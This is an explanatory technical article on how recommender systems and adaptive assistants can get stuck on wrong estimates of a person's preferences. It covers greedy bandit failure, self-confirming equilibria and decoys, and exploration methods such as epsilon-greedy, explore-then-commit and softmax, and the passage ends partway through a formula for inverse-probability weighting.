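# Exploration strategies for breaking self-confirming loops in preference learning

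## Why a wrong guess about what someone wants may never be corrected

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what they say, choose or do. It is most familiar from recommender systems, which online shops, video sites and music services use to decide what to show each user. A recommender system estimates how much a person would like each item, shows them items with high estimates, and revises the estimates when they react. An AI assistant that adapts its choices to its user works in much the same way.

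The reactions, however, cover only the items the system chose to show, and it chose them based on its estimates. If an estimate is too low, the system leaves the item out, the person never reacts to it, and the estimate stays too low. In a self-confirming loop like this one, a system acts on a belief about a person and so gathers only evidence that cannot correct it. The loop conceals a hidden preference, which is a liking the system has not detected because it never or hardly ever offered the option. The standard way out is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that does not look best in order to learn.

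### What the system observes

Early recommender systems asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, a 1994 news recommender, collected ratings, looked for readers with similar tastes and suggested what those readers had rated highly. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe how research has since turned to implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as viewing or buying. These data are noisy, since people sometimes buy things they turn out to dislike. They also usually lack negatives, because a view or purchase is recorded as a 1 and everything else is left blank. A blank can mean that a listener would hate a song or that nobody ever played it to them, and the data don't distinguish the two.

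The system starts each turn of the loop with an estimate for every option. It uses these estimates to choose one option, then observes the person's response to that option alone. In the simplest case, it updates only the chosen option's estimate before starting again.

A system that learns tastes from reactions usually cannot directly assess an action it does not take. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) identifies this restriction as the source of the difficulty of choosing between learning and earning. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that shows a visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks. The site learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. Slivkins contrasts this with full feedback, where an investor who buys one stock in the morning can see the evening prices of all the others, so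 a bad pick still shows what a better one would have earned. A shop that offers a song at some price learns more than the news site but less than the investor, because a sale implies that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, and a refusal rules out every higher one.

### The bandit problem

Mathematically, this situation is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. Each option is therefore called an arm. The reward is a number representing how much the person liked what the system chose, such as 1 for a song the listener enjoyed and 0 for one they didn't. In the basic version, each option has a fixed average reward,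 which the system doesn't know at the start.

A greedy system always exploits, which means choosing the option that already looks best, and never explores, which means choosing an option in order to learn. In every round, it picks the option with the highest estimated reward, which in the simplest case is the option's average reward so far.

Researchers judge such systems by their regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Write μ(a) for the true average reward of option a, μ* for the average reward of the best option, and aₜ for the option that the system picks in round t. The regret after T rounds is then

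$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

The formula uses true averages rather than actual outcomes, so a lucky evening with the worse option still adds to regret. This also means a system cannot compute its own regret, since it would need to know the averages it is trying to learn. Regret is a measure for an outside observer who already knows them. If regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the system is losing as much in the thousandth round as in the tenth, and has in effect stopped improving.

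### Two genres of music

Suppose an assistant picks music for one listener each evening. The listener likes a familiar genre, A, on 60% of evenings and an unfamiliar genre, B, on 80%, but the assistant knows neither figure. It plays each genre once, then chooses greedily, always playing the genre it currently estimates the listener is more likely to enjoy. The first two plays have four possible outcomes: the listener likes both, only A, only B, or neither.

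| First evening with A | First evening with B | Probability | What the greedy assistant does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| liked | disliked | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | plays A for ever |
| disliked | liked | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | plays B for ever |
| liked | liked | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | faces a tie, and may settle on either |
| disliked | disliked | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | faces a tie, and may settle on either |

After the outcome in the top row, A's average is 1 and B's is 0, and the assistant never plays B again. A's average will fall as the listener dislikes some of the later evenings, but it can never reach zero, because the first liked evening stays in the record. Even if the listener disliked the next 49 evenings, A's average would be 0.02, still above B's 0. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives this start, with a 0 from the best option and a 1 from another, as the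 classic case of greedy failure. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that such failure is far more general.

A listener caught in the trap enjoys about 60 evenings in 100 instead of the 80 that were available. By the regret formula, the loss is 0.8 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 liked evenings (strictly 19.8, since the one trial of B adds no regret), and after a thousand evenings it is about 200. Averaged over all listeners, this start alone reduces the number of liked evenings by about 2.4 in 100. Most people lose little or nothing by it, but about one in eight loses a quarter of the enjoyment available.

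The 12% is a lower bound, because starts that end in a tie can go wrong too. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) make the same calculation in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* for options with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, and for the same reason say that the greedy rule fails with probability "at least" 0.01. In the music example, suppose the assistant breaks ties by tossing a coin. If the listener disliked both genres at first, the assistant settles permanently on whichever genre gets the first like, which is A with probability 3/7. This adds 3.4 percentage points. If the listener liked both, the coin may pick B on an evening when the listener dislikes it. B's average then drops to one half while A's stays at 1, and with probability one third A's average never falls to one half. This adds at least 1.6 points, for a total of at least 17%. The 12% case is the easiest to follow, though, and is enough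 to show the problem.

The data collected in the loop don't reveal the error. The assistant predicts that the listener will like A on about 60% of evenings, and the listener does. An engineer who checked months of predictions against outcomes would find them accurate, because the assistant had played only A in that time.

### Why errors in one direction last

Both estimates are wrong at first. The assistant rates A at 1 when the true value is 0.6, and B at 0 when the true value is 0.8. After a few weeks, A's estimate has fallen to about 0.6, because the high estimate led the assistant to play A and each evening of A corrected it. B's estimate is still 0. Choosing an overestimated option exposes the error, but the system drops an underestimated option and never tests it again.

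More data of the same kind does not help. After playing genre A for a thousand evenings, the system can estimate the listener's liking for A to within a few percentage points, but its estimate for B still rests on one bad evening. The long history and narrow margin of error can even mislead someone inspecting the system, who has no reason to suspect that nearly all the data concerns one genre.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem about this asymmetry in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. It applies to any rule for collecting data that meets two conditions. The first is that a higher past average never makes the rule drop an option it would otherwise have chosen. The second is that, when the rule passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks (this condition isn't needed when there are only two options). Under such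 a rule, the recorded average of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value, and strictly below it whenever the option's own results affect how often the rule samples it. This happens because the rule takes more samples of an option that starts with good luck, which brings its average back towards the true value, but fewer of one that starts with bad luck, so that option's average tends to stay too low.

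Nie and colleagues give the exact bias for a greedy rule that tries each of two yes-or-no options once and then chooses one for a third round, with ties going to the first option. The bias is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for the first option and −½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for the second. With A as the first option and B as the second, the biases are −0.096 and −0.032, so the average estimate across many listeners after three evenings is about 0.50 for A and 0.77 for B. B still ranks above A, so a company that looked only at figures pooled over its users would see roughly the right ranking and no sign of a problem, even though the estimate of B is exactly zero for one listener in five.

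The bias need not fade with time either. In simulations with three options and 500 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs, Nie and colleagues found that the underestimate of the best option soon disappeared under a rule that explores, but levelled off and persisted under the greedy rule. Some greedy runs had locked on to a worse option, which could happen only if their record of the best option was too low.

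The theorem applies only to an option and a moment fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can turn positive when an analyst uses the data to decide when to stop and then looks up whichever option appears best. A system's current favourite may thus look better than it is, even while the options it has abandoned look worse than they are, and the system goes on to test only the favourite.

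### Self-confirming equilibrium

The term "self-confirming" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) uses it for a state in which every player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Players may still have false beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes, and if the same play repeats, they never see anything that contradicts those beliefs. A Nash equilibrium, the more familiar concept, is stricter because it requires beliefs about what would follow those moves to be correct too.

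The trapped music assistant fits the definition closely, with the listener's taste taking the place of the other player. Given estimates of 0.6 for A and 0 for B, playing A is the best choice, and the estimate for A is correct. The estimate for B is false, but the assistant never plays B.

The assistant's guess can stay wrong even if its model of how tastes work is correct. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, stress that players in a self-confirming equilibrium can have a correct model of their situation and still hold false beliefs, because some parts of the situation never generate data. They contrast this with misspecification, where the learner's model excludes the truth and even the observed results can lead to a wrong theory. The assistant's model, in which each genre has a fixed chance of pleasing the listener, is true by construction,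 so a better model of the same kind would not have corrected its guess.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call a false belief about untried actions a superstition. If a superstition makes a bad policy look good, the government adopts the policy, sees it fail and eventually drops it. Robert Lucas had warned about a case of this, in which a government relies on a statistical pattern that breaks down once the government acts on it. But when a superstition makes a good policy look bad, the government never tries the policy, so no new data arrive and the belief can last indefinitely. In one of their examples, a policy maker keeps inflation high because of a mistaken belief that low inflation would bring high unemployment, and so receives a payoff of 1 forever when 3 was available.

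Even some evidence about the neglected option may not be enough to correct a wrong guess. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that has two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and the refusing country gets nothing. The agency's economists conclude that refusal yields 0 and monopoly an average of 3.3. If both countries had refused at once, the investor would have stayed and each country would have received 4. The agency's data were accurate but covered only cases where one country refused alone. The agency could still have corrected its mistake by reasoning if it had known enough about the investor's interests to predict how the investor would respond to a joint refusal.

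To see how much harm each kind of error does, Fudenberg and Levine set up a bandit problem with a familiar option of known value and a new one that either succeeds or fails. The familiar option is worth as much as a new one that succeeds half the time. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of rounds in which the chooser picks the truly better option, with later rounds counting for less. An impatient chooser gives each round half the weight of the one before it, and a patient chooser gives it nine tenths.

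| Expected success rate of the new option | True rate | Score, impatient | Score, patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (too high) | 25% | 0.061 | 0.475 |
| 25% (too low) | 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 60% (too high) | 40% | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| 40% (too low) | 60% | 0.000 | 0.506 |

The impatient chooser never tries an option that looks worse than the familiar one, and so scores zero on both underestimates. A greedy system is the extreme case, since it gives the future no weight. A patient chooser still fails to correct a gross underestimate, but scores better on a mild one than on the matching overestimate (0.506 against 0.392), because trying the option settles the question and is also the better choice. The asymmetry is therefore best supported as a claim about learning. The chooser eventually discovers an overestimate, though perhaps after large losses, whereas an underestimate lasts until someone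 has a reason to test it. Even then, a chooser in the same model who tries the new option and has bad luck on the first few attempts goes back to the old one and stays there.

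## When a system that never explores stays wrong, and when it does not

The music assistant stays wrong because what it learns about genre A gives it no information about genre B. Real systems often have more information about how their options are related. A music service, for instance, can expect two similar songs to please the same people. Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when such information is enough for a greedy system to correct itself.

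### Decoys

In their model, the system starts with a list of candidate accounts of the person's preferences. Each account f assigns an average reward f(a) to each option a, and one account on the list, f*, is true. If the system knows nothing in advance, the list contains every combination of values, and each piece of prior knowledge removes some of them. In every round, the greedy system finds the account that best fits the rewards so far (by least squares) and chooses the option with the highest average reward under that account.

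A decoy is a false account that correctly predicts the result of the option it recommends. Write a* for the option that is truly best and a_dec for the option that the false account f_dec ranks first. Then f_dec is a decoy if

$$f_{dec}(a_{dec}) = f^{*}(a_{dec}) < f^{*}(a^{*})$$

The equality means that a system acting on the decoy gets the results it expects. The inequality means that it is missing something better.

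An inferior option is self-identifiable if learning its true average would be enough to show that it is not the best, because every account on the list that gives it that average ranks another option first. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior options are, which is equivalent to f* having no decoy on the list.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy system has sublinear regret, whatever data it starts with, exactly when no decoy exists. Sublinear means that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If there is a decoy and the system starts with one trial of each option, then with some probability p above zero it chooses a_dec in every later round. With T₀ initial trials, the expected regret after t rounds is therefore at least

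$$(t - T_0) \times p \times \left(f^{*}(a^{*}) - f^{*}(a_{dec})\right)$$

that is, the number of rounds times the probability of being trapped times the gap between the best option and the decoy's favourite.

For the two genres, the true account is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. Any account that gets A right but rates B below A is a decoy, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The published theorem assumes bell-shaped noise in the rewards, but for likes and dislikes the table of first evenings gives the probability directly. With 12%, the formula gives an average loss of 2.4 liked evenings per 100, as before, and with the fuller figure of 17%, about 3.4.

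Suppose the assistant knew that the two averages sum to 1.4. Learning that A's average is 0.6 would then reveal that B's is 0.8 and rule out the decoy. After the same unlucky start, the assistant still plays A at first. Say the listener has liked six of the first ten evenings of A and disliked the only evening of B. The best-fitting pair of values that sums to 1.4 is then about 0.67 for A and 0.73 for B, so the assistant switches to B without deliberately exploring.

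Knowing that the better genre pleases this listener on 80% of evenings would also let the assistant correct its mistake, because a genre that pleases them on only 60% cannot be the better one. But knowing only that the two rates differ by 20 percentage points would not be enough, because the other genre's rate could be 40% instead of 80%.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof assumes a finite list of accounts, so there is a smallest non-zero difference, Γ, between any option's true average and the value another account assigns it. Suppose there is no decoy and the system keeps choosing an inferior option. With K options, after roughly K/Γ² choices (ignoring logarithmic factors), the option's observed average is very probably within Γ/2 of its true average, and so closer to that than to any other value on the list. Accounts with a wrong value for this option then fit worse than the true account,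 so the best-fitting account must have the right value. By self-identifiability, every account with the right value ranks another option first, so the system stops choosing the inferior one. Summed over all options, the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The other half of the proof assumes there is a decoy and shows that the system can stay stuck on it forever. Two events are enough for this to happen. First, the initial trials of the other options give results close to the decoy's false values. Second, the average result of the option the decoy ranks highest stays close to its true value from then on. The decoy then remains the best fit in every round, so the system keeps choosing that option and gets no new data about the others. The two events are independent because they concern different options, and each has a positive probability, so the probability that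 both occur is also positive.

A greedy system's success where there is no decoy is only weak evidence that the greedy method is good. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost any method succeeds there, as long as it stops choosing an option once it is confident of the option's value and confident that the option is inferior.

Decoys are also common in problems where the options are related. Suppose a listener's score for a song goes up by 0.6 if it is fast and down by 0.6 if it is slow, then up by 0.2 if it has singing and down by 0.2 if it does not. Fast songs with singing score 0.8. A system that plays only fast instrumentals sees scores of 0.4, but weights of 0.2 for speed and −0.2 for singing would give the same score. Under those weights fast instrumentals are the best choice, so the system has no reason to try songs with singing. Slivkins and colleagues prove that nearly every linear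 problem has a decoy of this sort, made by reversing the person's preference on the feature that matters least. They find the same when the system assumes only that similar options have similar rewards.

### How likely the trap is

The theorem guarantees only that the probability is above zero, so it could be tiny. Banihashem and colleagues give more precise figures for two unrelated options with yes-or-no rewards, as in the music example. They model customers who arrive one at a time. Each reads all earlier reviews and buys the product that looks best, which amounts to one greedy system making all the choices.

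Trying each option several times before turning greedy does not rule out the trap. In ten trials of B, the chance that a listener dislikes it every time is only about one in ten million, but about 3% of listeners would like it five times or fewer. The assistant would then avoid B for as long as A's average stayed above B's. That may well be for ever, since the true figure for A is 60%.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that with N initial trials of each option, the probability of failure is at least on the order of 1/√N if the gap between the options is much smaller than 1/√N. Quadrupling the initial data then only halves this bound. For a fixed gap Δ, the bound starts to fall exponentially once N is well above 1/Δ², which is 25 for the two genres. A long trial period therefore protects people much better against large mistakes than against small ones.

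Mild optimism makes failure less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose the system scores each option by its average plus √(η/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the option and η sets the degree of optimism. The probability of failure falls exponentially as η rises, but for any fixed η it stays above zero, and regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Avoiding this requires η to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Pessimism, which subtracts the same kind of term, leaves failure about as likely as it is with plain averages. If only a random share q of customers are optimists, the regret from learning rises by a factor of about 1/q, but the probability of failure stays low even if all the others are pessimists.

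People also experiment for their own benefit. Someone who wants an image from an AI model may try several prompts and keep the best result. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether many such private experiments together provide enough exploration. In their model, each user knows the results of all earlier users and makes m decisions in a row, planned to maximise their own expected benefit. Each try subtracts a small amount from that benefit, and users may skip a turn.

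Collective learning still fails with positive probability for any fixed m, and regret averaged over the possible cases grows linearly. The failure comes from a run of bad early results for the better option. After enough of them, even m − 1 successes in a row would not raise its estimate above the other option's, so a user with only m decisions has no reason to try it. The proven lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows, but how fast the actual probability falls is an open question. In one exception, users cannot skip and care only about their best result, so someone whose first try succeeds cannot improve on that result with the remaining tries. If such users then choose at random, they keep testing both options and the group learns.

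### Varied circumstances can do the exploring

So far the system has faced the same choice in every round. In a contextual bandit problem, it first sees a context, a set of features describing the person or the occasion, and the best option may depend on it. Exploration can then happen by accident, because an option that looks poor for most people may look best for the next person.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that an option's average reward is a weighted sum of the features, with separate unknown weights for each option. Their main condition, covariate diversity, requires a number λ₀ > 0 such that for every vector u,

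$$\lambda_{\min}\left(E\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0$$

Here X is the list of features, and u is the difference between the system's current weights for the two options. The indicator 1{…} selects the contexts where the first option looks at least as good as the second. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much the features vary across those contexts in the direction where they vary least. Under this condition, each option looks best in some contexts however wrong the current estimates are, and those contexts differ enough to reveal all of the option's weights.

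If no feature vector is longer than x_max, each option is chosen with probability at least λ₀/x_max² in every round. The information about each option then grows steadily, and its estimated weights approach the true ones. With two options and some standard technical conditions, greedy regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the best rate any method can achieve. With more options, or without the diversity condition, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee success only with some probability.

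Even slight random variation in the contexts can be enough to keep a system that never explores from staying wrong. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lets an adversary pick the contexts, then adds a little random noise to every feature. The greedy system's average loss per round still shrinks towards zero, though more slowly when there is less noise.

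The reason is that in a contextual problem, a decoy has to match the truth in every context where the system acts on it, which is harder when contexts vary. Slivkins and colleagues show that no decoy can exist if one set of weights applies to all options and each option's features vary in every dimension, independently of the other options' features, because the results of any policy then determine all the weights. Decoys can exist again when an option has a feature that no other option shares, such as an instrument that only genre B relies on. They are also common when the system has no formula linking features to rewards and assumes only that similar people like similar things.

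Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First, a method for designers who don't know whether their contexts are varied enough. It starts greedy and checks whether the data on each option are becoming informative fast enough. If they are not, it switches to a standard one that explores.

### How greedy systems perform on real data

The largest test in favour of greedy systems comes from Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*. They took more than 500 datasets built for classification, where a program has to assign the right label to each example, and turned them into bandit problems. The method under test saw an example, chose a label and learned only whether that label was right. They compared the greedy rule with four kinds of exploration:

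- RegCB, a form of optimism, which in the version tested picks the option whose plausible best result is highest.
- Cover-NU, which trains several models to make different choices and picks among their recommendations.
- Bagging, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and so approximates Thompson sampling.
- Epsilon-greedy, which picks at random with a small probability.

The table gives the number of datasets on which greedy did significantly better than the rival, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. Each label, −1/0 or 0/1, gives the loss for a right answer followed by the loss for a wrong one.

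| Rival | 330 datasets, preset options, −1/0 | 330 datasets, preset options, 0/1 | 530 datasets, all options tuned, −1/0 | 530 datasets, all options tuned, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

In the first column, greedy comes a close second to RegCB. It beats epsilon-greedy in every column, so careless exploration can be worse than none. Greedy's advantage over the other methods disappears when Bietti and colleagues tune every method separately for each dataset, but such tuning favours the other methods because they have more settings to tune. The first two columns are closer to the situation of a designer who cannot test many settings in advance.

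Greedy did best on easy datasets, where an ordinary classifier makes few mistakes. It could struggle on small datasets, where Cover-NU explored more efficiently from the start, and it failed badly on some datasets. Because a greedy system always makes the same choice in the same situation, its records are also of little use for judging how another policy would have done.

### One listener and a million listeners

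The bake-off suits greedy systems in one respect that matters a great deal for preference learning: its contexts are about as varied as the dataset allows, because each example is a new case and the researchers shuffled the order. An assistant that serves one person with stable habits sees much less variety. If the same listener sits down at the same hour in the same mood every evening, X never changes. Estimates that make B look worse on one evening then make it look worse on all of them, and covariate diversity fails. As Kannan and colleagues point out, the ordinary bandit problem is the contextual problem with the same contexts in every round, and there the greedy rule has no useful worst-case guarantee.

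Some variation in the listener's life doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the assistant distinguishes weekdays from weekends and also allows for a general liking for each genre that is the same every day. This general liking enters the formula as a feature that always equals 1. If the estimated general liking for B is low enough, B looks worse than A on both weekdays and weekends, and the assistant never plays it. Any model with such a constant feature violates covariate diversity, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, though a greedy system may still succeed.

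A service with a million listeners has a constant feature too, but its estimate for B would have to be very low to make B look worse for all of them. B probably still looks best for a few people, perhaps because of their age or the other music they play. The service plays it to them, they like it, and the estimate rises for everyone with similar features. The service can therefore discover one person's hidden preference from other people's reactions.

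A varied population can substitute for exploration only for the part of a person's taste that the recorded features predict. If a listener likes B for reasons that nothing in the data reflects, other people's reactions do not reveal it, and a low estimate based on similar listeners may even keep the system from recommending B. A personal assistant would be most useful for finding the preferences that set its user apart from similar people, but a varied population helps least with those.

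### What the loop does to variety

Relying on a population's variety also assumes that the population stays varied. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated how feedback loops affect that variety. The researchers started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They ran eight kinds of recommender system for 24 simulated months, retraining each one every month. Simulated users took each item from the system's top 20 with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers tried adoption rates from 0 to 1.

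Barlacchi and colleagues measured each person's variety by how evenly they spread their consumption over the items they had consumed. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, slightly on Amazon and clearly on Last.fm. Earlier studies had found the same pattern alongside falling variety in the population as a whole, which is the "diversity paradox" of the title. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed users through time, each person's variety fell month after month at every adoption rate, including among heavy users of recommendations, who had started from a higher level.

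Recommendations cannot be the only cause, since variety also fell at an adoption rate of zero. When the simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites. Part of the fall may also come from measuring variety over an ever longer history, in which repeated favourites accumulate. Individual consumption can also become more even without users discovering anything new. On Last.fm, the SpectralCF system made it more even mostly by shifting attention among artists that people already played.

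The two datasets differ in how similar users became to one another. On Amazon, users became more alike over time, and more so at higher adoption rates. For three of the eight systems, the average overlap between two users' purchases was more than twice as high at full adoption as at no adoption. SpectralCF also concentrated total demand on fewer products, raising the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, where the catalogue is much larger and users' histories overlap less, the overlap was at most 15% higher at full adoption than at no adoption, and it fell very slightly over time.

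The Amazon result matters for greedy systems because many recommenders represent users mainly by what they have consumed. If the loop makes these histories more alike, the contexts vary less, and a greedy system gets less of the accidental exploration it depends on.

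## Exploring at random: epsilon-greedy and its variants

An assistant that serves one person with regular habits cannot rely on varied circumstances to do its exploring, so it has to explore deliberately. The simplest way is to make some choices at random. Epsilon-greedy does this with a small probability, ε, and otherwise chooses greedily:

1. Try each of the K options once and record its reward.
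2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below ε, pick one of the K options at random, with equal chances.
4. Otherwise, pick the option with the highest average reward so far.
5. Observe the reward, update the chosen option's average and go back to step 2.

A random pick can also land on the current favourite, so epsilon-greedy chooses the favourite with probability 1 − ε + ε/K in each round and each of the other options with probability ε/K.

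### The two genres again

With ε set to 0.1, the assistant now plays B on about 5% of evenings for the listener who liked the first evening of A and disliked the first evening of B. After n more typical trials, B's average is 0.8n/(n + 1), which is 0.6 for n = 3 and 0.64 for n = 4. B therefore needs about four more trials, or about 80 evenings, to overtake A. Some listeners will wait longer, but none will wait forever, because B always has a 5% chance of being played and its average eventually approaches the true value.

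While the assistant favours A, the listener loses 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 liked evenings per evening, or about 15 in all. Once the assistant favours B, it still plays A on 5% of evenings, so the listener loses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per evening. Over a thousand evenings, this listener loses about 24 liked evenings, compared with about 200 under the greedy rule.

A larger ε shortens the wait but raises the permanent cost:

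| ε | Evenings until B overtakes A | Liked evenings lost by then | Lost per 1,000 evenings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 159 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 5 | 30 |

Most listeners don't need random exploration to get unstuck, but they keep losing some liked evenings to it anyway. Suppose only the 12% with this unlucky start would get stuck, and everyone else has B as the favourite from the beginning. The greedy rule then loses an average of 2.4 liked evenings in the first 100, and epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 loses about 2.7. Over a thousand evenings, the figures are 24 and about 12. Random exploration therefore reduces the average loss only when people stay long enough.

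With K options, random exploration adds regret per round equal to ε times the average gap between the best option and all the K options. This amount never shrinks, because the rule keeps trying options after the data have shown them to be poor. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the εT term in the rule's regret bound to this continued exploration. A constant ε therefore frees the listener from the trap, but total regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

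### Exploring less over time

Lowering ε as the evidence builds up improves on a fixed ε. Slivkins gives a schedule in which ε in round t is roughly t^(−1/3), ignoring a factor that depends on the number of options, K, and a logarithm of t. The expected regret after t rounds is then at most of order t^(2/3) × (K log t)^(1/3), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A designer who knows roughly how far apart the options are can do better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the schedule ε = K/(d²t), where d is smaller than the gap between the best option and the runner-up. Regret grows only like (K log T)/d² under this schedule, but this guarantee no longer holds if d is too large. If ε falls much faster than 1/t, for example as 1/t², the rule makes only a finite number of random picks and can get stuck as a greedy rule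 does.

For the two genres, d can be just under 0.2, which makes ε about 50/t. The assistant picks at random on each of the first 50 evenings, half the time around evening 100, and 5% of the time around evening 1,000. This exploration loses about 20 liked evenings in the first thousand, twice as many as a constant ε of 0.1 would. The decaying schedule has a smaller total loss only after more than 2,000 evenings, or about six years. This fits the report in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) that Vermorel and Mohri found no practical advantage to decreasing ε in their experiments.

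Lowering ε also relies on tastes staying the same. Suppose a listener dislikes B on all of its first 50 trials and then comes to like it on 80% of evenings. B's average still includes the old dislikes, so B needs about 150 new trials to pass A's 60%. If B is tried on 5% of evenings, that takes 3,000 evenings, and longer if ε has fallen. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that a single change of this kind can give epsilon-greedy a regret of at least T/8 over T rounds, whatever the value of ε. A higher ε shortens the delay but adds regret from more random choices.

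### Exploring first, then committing

Explore-then-commit does all its exploring at the start. The system tries each option N times, picks the one with the highest average reward, and uses it in every later round.

Slivkins finds the best N by balancing the loss from exploring against the loss from committing to the wrong option. After N trials of each option, each average is very probably within √(2 log T/N) of the true value. If the system commits to the wrong one of two options, the gap between them is therefore at most about twice that amount, and the total loss after committing is at most of order T × √(log T/N). The loss from exploring is at most N. The two losses are about equal when N is T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3). With K options, the regret is of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3), the same as for epsilon-greedy with Slivkins's schedule.

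With 1,000 evenings ahead, following the formula literally would mean playing each genre about 190 times. The music assistant would lose 38 liked evenings before committing to a genre. The exploration is this long because the formula is designed to allow for gaps much smaller than 0.2. The system must also know T in advance.

A more flexible version uses the data to determine when to stop exploring. Once it commits, though, it cannot switch options, even if the chosen one later does poorly. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016) shows that for two options, its long-run regret is twice that of the best rules that never commit. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives lower bounds for rules that commit, and the bound is four times as high for a rule that has to work for any gap as for one designed for a known gap.

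### Softmax choice

Epsilon-greedy gives a slightly worse option the same chance as a hopeless one. Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, instead makes the chance depend on the estimates. If μ̂ᵢ is the average reward of option i so far, the system picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\eta \hat{\mu}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\eta \hat{\mu}_j}}$$

At η = 0 all options are equally likely, and as η rises the choice becomes greedier.

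The weakness of softmax is that it treats a low average from one trial the same as one from a thousand. Suppose A's estimate has settled at 0.6 and B's is still 0. With η = 5, the assistant plays B on about 5% of evenings, as epsilon-greedy did. But once both estimates are correct, at 0.6 and 0.8, it plays A on 27% of evenings and loses an average of 0.054 liked evenings per evening, compared with 0.01 for epsilon-greedy. Raising η to 14.7 cuts A's share to 5%, but while B is still underestimated at 0, the assistant would retry it only once in about 6,900 evenings.

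*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2017) proves that no schedule in which η only rises solves this problem. To reach the best possible regret with two options whose averages differ by Δ, η must grow at least as fast as (log t)/Δ, or about 5 log t for a gap of 0.2, even if the system already has the right averages. But if η exceeds 2 log t from the start, the rule commits too early on some problems and its regret is linear. Keeping η constant for a long initial period gives logarithmic regret, but this requires knowing Δ and T and amounts to exploring first and then committing. The paper also presents a version that accounts for uncertainty by adding more noise to the scores of less-tried options.

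Softmax does better when many options are nearly as good as the best, because a random pick usually lands on another good option and so adds little regret. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* that its expected regret then grows roughly like m + T/m, where m is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. With about √T options, that is roughly √T, which a greedy rule also achieves. A system recommending from a large music catalogue may therefore have low regret because it has found enough other songs that someone enjoys, even if it hasn't found their hidden preferences.

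### What random choices add to the records

Random choices also make the system's records more useful. If the system stores the probability with which it made each choice, analysts can estimate how a different policy would have done without trying it on anyone. The method is inverse-probability weighting. For n recorded rounds, *Taming the Monster* (2014) gives the estimate of the average reward of a policy π as

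$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{r_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}}{p_t(a_t)}$$

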